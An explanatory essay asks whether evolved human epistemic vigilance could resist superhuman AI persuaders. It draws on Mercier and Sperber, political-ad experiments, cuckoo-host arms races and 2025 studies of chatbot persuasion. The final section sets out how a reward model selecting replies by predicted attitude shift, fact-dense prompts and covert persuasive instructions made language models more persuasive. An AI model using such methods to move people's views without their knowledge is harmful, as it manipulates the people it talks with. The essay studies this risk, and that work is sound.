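# Can human vigilance, evolved against human persuaders, withstand superhuman ones?

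## Epistemic vigilance and its record against human persuaders

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms people use to check communicated information and its source before accepting it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) gave the theory its classic form in *Epistemic Vigilance*, arguing that humans rely on what others tell them far more than other animals do, and can do so safely only because they filter what they hear.

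Epistemic vigilance evolved when every speaker was human, and each person develops it further by dealing with relatives, friends, sellers and politicians. Some speakers are now machines, which developers can optimise to change minds. A superhuman persuader would be a system clearly better than the best human persuaders at several kinds of persuasion, such as winning political arguments, selling products and raising money. Whether people could withstand one depends a good deal on how vigilance works and how well it has worked against human persuaders so far.

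### Why listeners need a filter

The case for a filter starts from the different aims of listeners and speakers. Listeners try to understand a message in the hope of learning something true and relevant. Speakers want to produce some effect on their listeners, and the message most likely to produce it may be true or false. Their interests often overlap but rarely coincide exactly. If speakers could mislead without consequences for themselves, listeners would lose by listening, and over evolutionary time they would stop, leaving speakers with nobody to influence.

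Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS and one of Sperber's co-authors, illustrated the point with two examples in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of wild dogs. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs gain by heeding the display and looking for easier prey. A human foetus, by contrast, has no honest way to signal how much nourishment it needs. Foetus and mother both release large amounts of hormones in a kind of tug-of-war, and the mother ends up giving about what she would have given anyway.

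Because people communicate constantly and about nearly everything, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to gain on average. But listeners can still lose heavily to particular speakers, and the inference covers only the mix of speakers they have actually met.

Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also track where others are heading, mostly without being aware of it, and pay more attention when someone behaves erratically.

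### Checking the speaker and checking the message

Source vigilance means checking whether a speaker is competent on the topic, whether she is honest, and what she stands to gain. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whose friends can generally trust her on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. She knows just as much about prints when she is selling, but a vigilant friend discounts her word because she has an interest in the sale.

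Judging every speaker by topic, audience and occasion is hard work, so people also rely on general impressions. They base these on cues, which are observable features, such as fluency or warmth, that listeners use to judge whether to trust a speaker. People form these impressions quickly. In a 2006 experiment by Willis and Todorov, some participants saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and others looked for as long as they liked. The two sets of trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.73. Children also start choosing whom to trust at an early age. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been kind and accurate, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false.

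Content vigilance means checking whether what a speaker says fits prior beliefs and is well argued. Just understanding a sentence brings some related beliefs to mind, so the listener notices if the sentence contradicts them. The listener's response then depends partly on the source. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the claim. If Gil, who looks to be in his early twenties, says he is 29, the listener drops the earlier guess and believes him. The case is harder if Lucy, whom the listener also trusts, says that Gil must be over thirty, because the listener then has to give up either the guess or some confidence in Lucy.

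A speaker who expects doubt can try to overcome it with an argument. In another example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does but expects Andy to reject the bare claim, so she mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy accepts this, sees what it implies, and may well change his mind. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that argument produces the most dramatic changes of mind, whereas bare assertion moves people only modestly. For example, people who have estimated the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's estimate move, on average, about a third of the way towards it.

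A skilled persuader can therefore often get past content vigilance by finding premises that the listener already accepts and that seem to support the desired conclusion, even if that conclusion is false.

### Two accounts of its origin

On one account, vigilance evolved through an arms race. Early listeners were gullible, deceivers exploited them, listeners evolved defences, and deceivers evolved ways round those defences. Supporters of epistemic vigilance have used the same language. Shieber's *An Idle and Most False Imposition* quotes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who in 2020 described human communication as an "arms race" between persuasiveness and protection from deception.

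In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier rejects this picture in favour of what he calls open vigilance, the view that people evolved from accepting little to accepting more as their means of checking improved. He starts with evidence from other apes. Adult chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points at something to help them, while human babies understand pointing shortly after their first birthday. If our common ancestor resembled chimpanzees in this respect, human evolution began with listeners who were closed to most messages. Arms races also tend to preserve the status quo, whereas human communication has expanded enormously.

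Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, a magazine article that makes the same argument, uses an analogy to diet instead of an arms race. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, and refuse even those if they lie on a flat surface. Rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible, so they need much better ways of detecting poisons. The article argues that openness to communication and vigilance toward it likewise grew together.

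On the arms-race account, sophisticated defences evolved on top of an older gullibility, so a listener whose defences are overwhelmed becomes credulous. Mercier argues instead that they evolved on top of an older conservatism, so the same listener would become stubborn and reject most messages.

During the Korean War, Chinese and North Korean captors subjected American prisoners to beatings, hunger and sleep deprivation along with communist teaching. When the war ended, 23 of about 4,400 captives (half a percent) chose to go to China. Reason argues that even these were probably not converts, since they had collaborated in the camps and feared courts-martial at home. Subliminal advertising is another test of vigilance, because a message too brief for conscious perception should evade any sophisticated check. The famous early demonstrations with soft-drink advertisements in a cinema never took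 place, and later experiments found no meaningful influence on behaviour.

The third comes from the laboratory and at first favoured the arms race. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Some participants were distracted just as the signal arrived, and they later tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that the mind accepts first and doubts afterwards, if it has the capacity to spare. But it makes little difference to an English speaker whether a claim about Hopi vocabulary is false. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that people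 believe by default.

This evidence supports Mercier's view about listeners whose vigilance someone has impaired or bypassed through exhaustion, distraction or subliminal messages. We can learn little from the prisoners of war about a persuader who leaves vigilance fully working and supplies messages that pass it. Mercier himself notes that interrogators get better results by building trust and engaging a suspect in discussion than by using sleep deprivation, which suggests that effective methods satisfy vigilance rather than disable it.

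### How researchers measure persuasion

Most modern evidence on human persuaders comes from randomised experiments. Researchers divide participants at random into a group that meets the persuader and a control group that does not. The control group may see nothing, or it may see a placebo, which is a message on an unrelated subject. Both groups then answer the same question, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages:

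persuasive effect = average attitude of the exposed group − average attitude of the control group

If the exposed group averages 53 and the control group 50, the effect is 3 percentage points (pp). Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except exposure, so the difference is due to the message and chance. Chance can hide small effects, so an experiment needs thousands of participants to distinguish an effect of 1 pp from none.

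An average also doesn't show how much each person changed. An effect of 3 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 3 points, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move. Movements in opposite directions can cancel out entirely. Many political scientists suspected that the small averages in their field hid messages that worked very well on the right audience and badly on others.

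### The record of advertising and propaganda

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020), tested that suspicion during the 2016 American presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they recruited a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to watch either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Participants then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. In total, the researchers ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants.

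On average, an advertisement moved its target's rating by 0.049 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the direction its makers wanted, equivalent to a little over 1 point on a 0-to-100 scale. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero even with so many participants.

| Outcome | Average effect | Spread between experiments (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
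| Candidate's rating, 1 to 5 scale | 0.049 points | 0.07 points |
| Intention to vote for the candidate | 0.7 pp | 2 pp |

If most advertisements have effects within two standard deviations of the mean, even an unusually effective one would raise a rating by about 0.19 points, or just under 5 percentage points. The largest positive estimate from any single week was 0.432 points, according to the paper's later *Errata*, but samples of this size produce such outliers by chance. Coppock and colleagues also did not find the large hidden differences that theory had led them to look for. Attack advertisements did about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

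Other researchers have found similar results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with advertisements that gathered more than 1.1 million impressions, and found a small effect on actual vote shares, measured by precinct. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed a complete archive of 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on their own material in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. They found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were. A campaign can therefore do somewhat better than average through a modest form of optimisation, testing many advertisements and broadcasting the best.

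The experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck are a limited test of vigilance. Each measured the effect of one or two more advertisements, not of a whole campaign, in a contest where hundreds of thousands had already aired, and the candidates were among the best-known people in the country. Advertisements are also among the easiest messages to resist. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that viewers suspect a conflict of interest, know little about the sender's competence, and hear no argument of any length, so they can judge the message only by how well it fits what they already believe. He also described an experiment in which canvassers talked with people at their doors for about 20 minutes about transgender rights. That too had only a small effect, though a discernible one.

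Mercier interprets the history of propaganda the same way. During the Second World War, he said, German propagandists tried to discredit the BBC because they could no longer get Germans to believe German broadcasts. He thinks the Russian government has done more to keep foreign reporting on Ukraine away from its citizens than to change their opinions, and he notes that the Chinese authorities often use celebrity gossip to distract people from an awkward story. These are a specialist's interpretations, and the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence from the advertising experiments. They also describe governments that got much of what they wanted by controlling what people could hear, without persuading anyone.

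### Scams, cults and false beliefs

Swindlers do take people's savings, and cults win members. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, pressed him on cases where people harm themselves by acting on a false belief. One was multilevel marketing, in which a company's sellers earn commission on the sales of people they recruit. Wiblin said only the first few percent who join can hope to profit. Another was day trading, the rapid buying and selling of shares by amateurs, most of whom lose money.

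Mercier's general reply is that demand explains such cases better than persuasion does. Day traders resemble gamblers, who do not need to be persuaded to gamble. People join religious groups and cults for the company or the status, and take up the doctrine later. False beliefs spread without a skilled persuader when they match common intuitions. Perhaps a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, most of them without having heard of the Greek and Roman physicians who wrote in its favour. Mercier also calls many odd beliefs "reflective", meaning that people profess them sincerely but hardly act on them. For example, people who say the CIA is all-powerful and murderous denounce it in public, which they would not do if they really feared it.

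He was less sure about multilevel marketing. He said he did not know how much harm it does, and he accepted Wiblin's suggestion that the schemes exploit trust between friends. He also named a consistent weakness in vigilance. People fail to notice when many voices repeat a single source, so they count one opinion several times.

The appeal to demand answers the charge of gullibility better than the worry about persuasion, because a persuader can look for whatever people already want or find intuitive and push there, where content vigilance offers little resistance. A small average effect can also mean many victims. A swindler who writes to a million people and convinces one in a thousand has an average effect of a tenth of a percentage point and a thousand victims. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* similarly accepts that people are much less gullible than their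 reputation suggests, but doubts that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful.

### Philosophers who doubt the filter

Shieber, a philosopher, grants that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance reliably tracks the truth. His main evidence is research on lie detection, where average accuracy has rarely exceeded 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Customs officials and police officers are also unreliable at detecting lies. Shieber argues that people judge competence unreliably too. In a 2009 study by Antonakis and Dalgas, adults and children who saw only photographs of political candidates picked the winners of real elections more than 70 percent of the time. Since faces do not reveal intelligence, Shieber concludes that voters were responding to looks. He proposes that people watch each other mainly for social status.

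Sperber and colleagues had already conceded that people are bad at detecting lies, and noted that adults fail to catch even three-year-olds. They put more weight on how people adjust trust to the situation, the speaker and the topic. Joan's friends do not need to read her face, because they know that she has a print to sell. This defence seems right but limited, because vigilance then depends on knowing what the speaker wants, and a competent deceiver will try to hide that.

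A second dispute concerns why testimony is mostly reliable. Michaelian argues in *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) that the main reason is that speakers are generally honest, so listeners seldom need to detect deception. Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that this honesty is to a large extent an effect of vigilance. On Michaelian's view, the everyday success of human communication is poor evidence that vigilance could stop a determined deceiver. Sperber's view implies that vigilance works partly by deterrence, which requires a speaker with something to lose. On either view, the record against human persuaders may not carry over to speakers with no reputation at stake, which may include some machines.

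### Three senses of "withstand"

"Withstand" can mean three things in these disputes. People may withstand a persuader by accepting its true claims more readily than its false ones. They may be little affected by its claims, whether true or false. Or they may change their minds but recover later, as the effect fades or they find out they were wrong.

How well people withstand human persuaders depends on what "withstand" means. Political advertising has small effects on people, and they seem to recover from these, as Coppock, Green and Porter cite earlier studies in which the effects of political messages faded quickly. The advertising experiments don't show whether people can tell true from false, because none of them compared honest advertisements with dishonest ones, and the research on lie detection is discouraging.

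Someone who resists persuasion by ignoring every message also learns nothing. Mercier thinks rejecting good information is already a more common error than accepting bad information, since people who refuse vaccines have usually heard the correct information and rejected it. Wiblin suggested to him that if convincing fakes became easy to make and trusted institutions failed, the result would be mass stubbornness rather than mass persuasion. Mercier agreed, but he expects demand for the truth to keep some trustworthy sources alive.

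### The worry in three premises

The argument that vigilance might fail against a superhuman persuader has three premises:

1. Evolution and experience tuned the filter on human inputs.
2. An optimised persuader can produce inputs outside that range.
3. Outside that range, the filter errs toward acceptance.

Few people dispute the first. Mercier himself accepts that human cognition evolved for a different informational environment and that this leads to mistakes. When Wiblin compared modern persuasion to snack foods engineered to exploit evolved tastes, Mercier replied that the damage is smaller than one might expect, since even overweight people miss their calorie target by something like 10 percent. That figure is rough, and small daily errors in the same direction add up in diet and perhaps in belief.

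Whether the second premise holds depends partly on engineering. It would hold if a system could, for example, display more relevant knowledge or patience than any human speaker, or fit its messages more closely to one listener's existing beliefs. A system might also persuade well without exceeding human abilities. The advertising experiments measured what ordinary professionals achieve with short messages, and a system that matched the best human persuader in every conversation could have much larger effects while staying within the range that people know.

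The two accounts of origin disagree on the third premise: the arms-race account predicts that people will be credulous beyond the familiar range, while open vigilance predicts that they will reject what they hear. Both could be right, but about different messages. A message that lacks the usual signs of competence and goodwill gives a listener no reason to accept it, and the evidence from brainwashing and subliminal advertising suggests that such messages don't persuade people. But people might accept a message that shows those signs more strongly than any human speaker could. They have learned to trust speakers more when they seem more knowledgeable, fluent or warm, and nothing in Mercier's evidence shows that they would stop doing so when a speaker exceeds the human range.

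## Animals facing signals their defences did not evolve to resist

Some animals respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of a familiar signal, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the signal itself. Herring gulls, for example, prefer a model egg that is slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. People who trust fluent or knowledgeable speakers might respond similarly to machines. The most detailed evidence on how such signals get past a defence comes from brood parasites, birds that lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave the hosts to raise the young.

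### Rejecting the egg and feeding the chick

A female common cuckoo takes less than ten seconds to remove one egg from the nest of a small bird, such as a reed warbler, and lay her own in its place. Her chick hatches first and, while still blind, pushes the other eggs out. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999), the foster parents then feed it for about five weeks, even as it grows to six times their weight.

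Cuckoo hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject many that differ. Birds that nest in holes or feed their young on seeds are unsuitable hosts for cuckoos, and they seldom reject strange eggs, so egg rejection probably evolved in response to cuckoos. Yet reed warblers that throw out a foreign egg will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like their own young.

Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, explained such contrasts as products of an arms race between parasites and hosts. According to *Arms Races and Manipulation, Part II* (2006), a reader's notes on Dawkins's later work, he reasoned that selection on hosts is stronger at the egg stage because a host that detects the egg can save a whole breeding cycle, while one that detects the grown chick saves a few days at most, probably too late to breed again. Dawkins also suggested that the chick's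 size and enormous gape might act on the foster parent like a drug.

Davies and his colleagues put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, each as heavy as a cuckoo chick, into reed warbler nests. The warblers fed them less than they would feed a cuckoo, but when a loudspeaker beside the nest played a cuckoo's begging calls, they fed them just as much as a cuckoo. The cuckoo's call is so rapid that it sounds like a whole brood, and a recording of a real warbler brood had the same effect. The cuckoo therefore gets its food by imitating a cue that parents normally rely on. The parents' response is within the normal range, since they bring a cuckoo about as much food as an average brood of their own, and larger broods can make them work harder.

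The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed in 1993 that hosts might even do best by accepting every chick. If warblers learned to recognise their young from the first brood they raised, a pair with a cuckoo in its first nest would learn only the cuckoo's appearance and reject its own chicks from then on. Learning to recognise eggs is safer because the cuckoo's egg lies beside the host's own.

Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, doubts this explanation because first-time breeders in many host species already reject foreign eggs, which suggests that recognition does not always depend on learning. He also corrects the textbook claim that hosts never reject chicks. Gerygones, small Australian songbirds, pick up living bronze-cuckoo chicks in their beaks and throw them out. Grim argues that hosts good at rejecting eggs seldom meet a parasitic chick, so they are under little pressure to evolve a defence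 against one. Gerygones accept cuckoo eggs, which are dark and hard to see in their covered nests, so they meet the chicks more often.

### Which side leads an arms race

Dawkins and Krebs proposed the life-dinner principle, which holds that the side with more to lose should lead in an evolutionary arms race. A rabbit that fails to outrun a fox loses its life, but the fox that fails to catch it loses only its dinner, so selection should act more strongly on rabbits and keep their defences ahead. In 1982 Dawkins added the rare-enemy principle, which often predicts the opposite. If foxes are scarce, most rabbits never have to outrun one, and a better defence brings them little benefit.

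Both principles were verbal arguments until McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put them into one mathematical model. The model treats an animal's expected lifespan as its evolutionary success. Prey die from attacks or from other causes, and predators die from hunger or from other causes. Selection is stronger on the prey only when

b < (a × p)² × (predators ÷ prey) × (m₁ ÷ m₂)

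Here b measures how sharply hunger shortens a predator's life, a is the number of attacks per predator per unit of time, and p is the share of attacks that kill. The last ratio compares the death rates of predators (m₁) and prey (m₂) from other causes. Suppose each predator attacks once per unit of time, half of the attacks kill, and predators and prey die from other causes at the same rate. With equal numbers of predators and prey, selection is stronger on the prey if b is below 0.25. With a hundred prey for each predator, b must be below 0.0025, so the life-dinner principle holds only if hunger barely shortens predators' lives.

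In a second model, McLean and colleagues let the running speeds of both species evolve. Predators gained the advantage when prey greatly outnumbered them, in some cases until almost every attack succeeded. Prey never reached the point where almost every attack failed, because hungry predators come under strong selection to improve. The life-dinner principle holds when other things are equal, but differences in numbers easily override it. Both models keep population sizes fixed and assume that greater speed has no drawbacks, so real arms races may well turn out differently.

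The ecologist Peter Abrams had already raised a more basic objection in a 1986 paper subtitled "the failure of the arms-race analogy". As McLean and colleagues summarise it, adaptation on one side need not provoke escalation on the other. Better defences may increase the number of prey, for example, so that predators encounter prey often enough to make up for a lower success rate. The predators are then under less selection pressure to improve. If Abrams is right, we can't assume that either side will keep pace with improvements in the other.

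### Responses that selection never shaped

The rare-enemy principle concerns enemies that a species seldom meets. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002), in *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, considered signals that a species has not met at all. They started from a simple game between an actor, such as a male bird, and a reactor, such as a female deciding how much effort to put into breeding. If the male is present and the female makes effort x, the payoffs are:

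- male: x
- female: x − x²

The female does best with an effort of 0.5, but the male always gains when she makes more. If she could recognise him without error, her effort would settle at 0.5.

Enquist and colleagues then let males vary in appearance and gave females a separate response to each appearance. In simulations with only one possible appearance, effort stayed at 0.5. With two or more, it never settled, and the more appearances males could take on, the more effort they obtained. Selection acts only on responses to appearances that females meet. Their responses to other appearances drift at random, some of them upwards. When a male is born with an appearance that triggers excessive effort, he leaves more offspring and the appearance spreads. Females evolve a weaker response to it, but by then their responses to other unused appearances have drifted too.

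The males gained because selection picked out the unfamiliar appearances that worked, so such appearances did not have to be effective on average. Each mutation replaced a female's response to one appearance with a random number between 0 and 1, and the average of such numbers, 0.5, is exactly her best response. A persuader that can test many messages could likewise gain by selecting the ones that work, even if listeners reject most unfamiliar messages.

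Real animals cannot store a separate response to every stimulus. As Enquist and colleagues point out, even a thousand on-off receptors allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. So animals generalise from what they know, which limits how far their responses to new things can stray. When the researchers replaced the separate responses with a small artificial neural network, which also generalises, manipulation decreased but did not disappear. The actors became better at manipulating the reactors when the researchers stopped the reactors from evolving, and the reactors reached their best response when the actors were stopped instead. Adding receptors made the reactors easier to manipulate on average, because they could respond to more kinds of stimulus.

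In a 1996 experiment, the biologist William Rice let male fruit flies evolve while preventing the females from evolving. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at mating with females that had already mated, and the females exposed to them died at higher rates.

Enquist and colleagues think their argument applies especially to human culture, because artists and advertisers invent new stimuli within a single lifetime, far too fast for genetic defences to keep up. They note that traffic authorities put up plain road signs, while shops and restaurants, whose interests conflict more with those of passers-by, put up large and ornate ones. This example illustrates their argument but does not test it. They also predict that an advertisement will lose its effect as consumers adapt to it, which means that people have defences that do not depend on genetic change. The small effects of political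 advertising suggest that these defences can be quite strong.

### From birds to human listeners

The animal evidence mainly supports the first premise of the worry about superhuman persuaders, that evolution and experience tuned people's filter to human speakers. Birds with no history of contact with cuckoos mostly lack defences against their eggs, and machine persuaders are an extreme case of a rare enemy, since no human ancestor met one. The gull evidence gives some support to the second premise, because it shows that a stimulus can be more effective than anything in the animal's normal range, but it does not show that such a stimulus exists for human judgements of whom to believe.

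The evidence on the third premise, that the filter errs toward acceptance outside its usual range, is mixed. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played cuckoo begging calls beside the nests of barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos seldom use swallows as hosts. They expected the parents to bring more food, but males made fewer feeding visits than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording, and females did the same for one of the two kinds of cuckoo call. However, the swallows still had their own chicks in the nest, and the cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow ones. Tian and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which great tits, which are not hosts of the shiny cowbird, fed their young more when they heard its begging calls. Open vigilance would roughly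 predict the swallows' behaviour but not the great tits'. An unfamiliar signal seems to work only if it fits the receiver's existing responses.

The analogy with genetic arms races is weaker where animals can adjust within a lifetime, as even reed warblers do. At Wicken Fen in England, Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, found that the share of warbler nests with cuckoo eggs fell from 24 percent in 1985 to 1 percent in 2012. The warblers rejected 31 of 42 obviously foreign model eggs in the mid-1980s but only 11 of 59 in 2012. Davies had calculated that the early part of this decline in rejection was too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably lowering their defences as the threat from cuckoos decreased. People can presumably adjust at least as flexibly, becoming either more or less vigilant.

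But learning requires some sign that a mistake has happened. Someone who loses money to a swindler usually finds out, but someone who picks up a false opinion about tax policy in a conversation may never find out. The manipulator can learn too. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes bronze-cuckoo chicks that researchers moved from their usual hosts' nests to thornbill nests. Over the following days, the chicks' begging calls came to resemble those of young thornbills. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* presents a model of egg rejection in which hosts that relied more on learning became more discriminating, but the parasites' eggs became better imitations. In such a contest, a developer may be able to revise a persuasive system faster than its listeners learn to recognise its methods.

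Warnings can make up for some of what individuals fail to learn. After people in distinctive masks captured some American crows, crows that had never been caught learned to mob anyone wearing those masks, and the habit lasted at least five years, according to *Social learning and culture in birds*. Reed warblers respond to warnings more cautiously. In the experiments in *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences*, they rejected eggs more often only if they had both seen a cuckoo at their own nest and noticed their neighbours' alarm. Warnings also have a drawback, since great reed warblers' alarm calls attract cuckoos, as researchers in Hungary reported in *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention*.

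Human language makes warnings much more powerful, because people can describe a trick to others who have never seen it, but someone has to spot the trick first. Many people can examine a misleading television advertisement, but others may never see a private conversation between one person and a machine.

People can also refuse to listen, but warblers cannot ignore all begging without starving their own young. They can choose whether to reject suspicious eggs, and Davies and his colleagues calculated the results of accepting and rejecting when the cuckoo's egg closely resembles the host's. A warbler that rejects picks the wrong egg in 30 percent of cases and may break some of its own eggs while removing the cuckoo's. The table gives the average number of the host's own eggs that survive under each policy.

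| Policy | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject suspicious eggs | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Reed warblers benefit from rejecting eggs only if cuckoos use more than about 19 percent of their nests. Across Britain, cuckoos used about 6 percent, so most warblers did better to accept, although those with a cuckoo egg lost their whole brood. People who get mostly good information from a machine face a similar choice. If they stop listening, they avoid its deceptions but lose its help. When deceptions are rare or do little harm, they may do better to keep listening, but a single serious deception could still harm one of them badly.

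## The 2025 experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive

The risk of listening to a machine depends partly on how much it can change people's views. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 large language models were. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a total of 707 political positions. Their paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, covers three experiments with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

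### What a participant did

The participants were adults in the UK who do paid surveys on the website Prolific. Each first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, which screened out careless respondents, and read in a consent form that they might talk with an AI model. They then saw a political position, for example that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if this made food, fuel and housing more expensive. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words.

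People in the treatment group then exchanged messages with a model instructed to win them over, or to strengthen their agreement if they already agreed, without revealing that aim. Afterwards the participants answered the same three questions again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

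The average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points (pp). Part of it came from interaction, since a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect almost 3 pp larger than the 6.1 pp effect of a 200-word message written by the same model. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction in two smaller American studies, but small samples can easily miss a difference of that size.

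Hackenburg and colleagues questioned some participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

### Larger models and newer training

Researchers often measure a model's scale by the amount of computing used in its initial training on text. Larger models might persuade better, but they also tend to differ from smaller ones in their post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. To isolate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of very different sizes the same post-training for conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.83 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Across all 17 models in the analysis of scale, it added 1.59 percentage points.

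The pattern disappeared among models that their developers had post-trained themselves, using methods they mostly keep secret. For these models, a tenfold increase added 0.32 pp (margin of error −1.18 to 1.85). The most persuasive was the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at 11.8 pp. It did better than GPT-4.5 (10.5 pp) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1 pp), although outside estimates suggest that their developers used roughly five and twelve times as much computing, respectively.

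An older version of GPT-4o, from August 2024, shifted opinions by only 8.6 pp. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed by 3.5 pp. They are probably the same size, so the difference presumably comes from changes in post-training. This difference is slightly larger than the gain that the trend for all models implies for a hundredfold increase in computing. Nothing in the paper suggests that OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4o better at changing political opinions, so a developer may be able to produce a much more persuasive model without meaning to.

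### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways to make models more persuasive. The simpler was to train them to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's attitudes more than expected. This added 0.26 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies by how far each is likely to move the listener. It worked as follows:

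1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, in which they had measured each participant's attitude before and after.
2. They cut every conversation into partial ones, consisting of the first turn, the first two turns, and so on.
3. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. It also had to predict the participant's next message, their ratings of the conversation, and whether they had marked the latest reply as compelling. These extra tasks made it less likely to latch on to accidents in the data.
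4. In the later experiments, each time a participant wrote something, the persuading model produced 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
5. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This process did not train the persuading model. The reward model selected a reply at each turn of each listener's conversation, unlike a campaign that picks its best advertisement once and broadcasts it to everyone.

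Among open models, the method added 2.32 percentage points to an average effect of 7.3 points. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that the reward model raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, from about 6 to about 9 points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop someone with modest means from building a persuasive system.

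The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 percentage points to an average of 9.8, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice. The researchers also had the reward model compare only replies that followed the same instructions. They expect a wider choice would have produced larger gains.

### Instructions and personal data

In each conversation, the model received one of eight sets of instructions at random. The most basic told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others prescribed techniques from research on human persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or deep canvassing, which means listening at length before arguing. The most effective instructions told the model to focus on facts and evidence, especially ones the participant was unlikely to know. Their effect was 10.6 pp, 27 percent more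 than the basic instructions' 8.3 pp. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instructions. These techniques may still work well for human speakers, since people may doubt that a machine's sympathy is real.

Tailoring arguments to personal data, which many people have worried would be how AI systems persuade, added only 0.43 percentage points on average in Hackenburg and colleagues' tests, and no version added more than 1 point. In one version, they told the model what the participant thought about the issue and why. In others, they trained models, or the reward model, on data that also included age, education, party and other personal details. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) detected no advantage for tailored messages from GPT-4.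 These results fit the finding from American campaign advertisements that different kinds of people respond to the same message in much the same way.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing (trend for all models) | 10.6 pp | 1.59 pp |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.32 pp |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 0.63 pp |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | 2.29 pp |
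| Personalisation | 8.5 pp | 0.43 pp |

### Facts, true and false

Because the fact-based instructions had succeeded, Hackenburg and colleagues examined claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, whether or not they are true. Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce more persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects between the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

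This is good evidence that claims matter, but it doesn't show that their number is the only cause. The researchers randomly assigned instructions, not the number of claims, and a model told to present evidence may also sound more expert or argue more coherently. Among open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 pp each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 pp of the 2.32 pp gain, so the reward model was probably selecting for something else as well.

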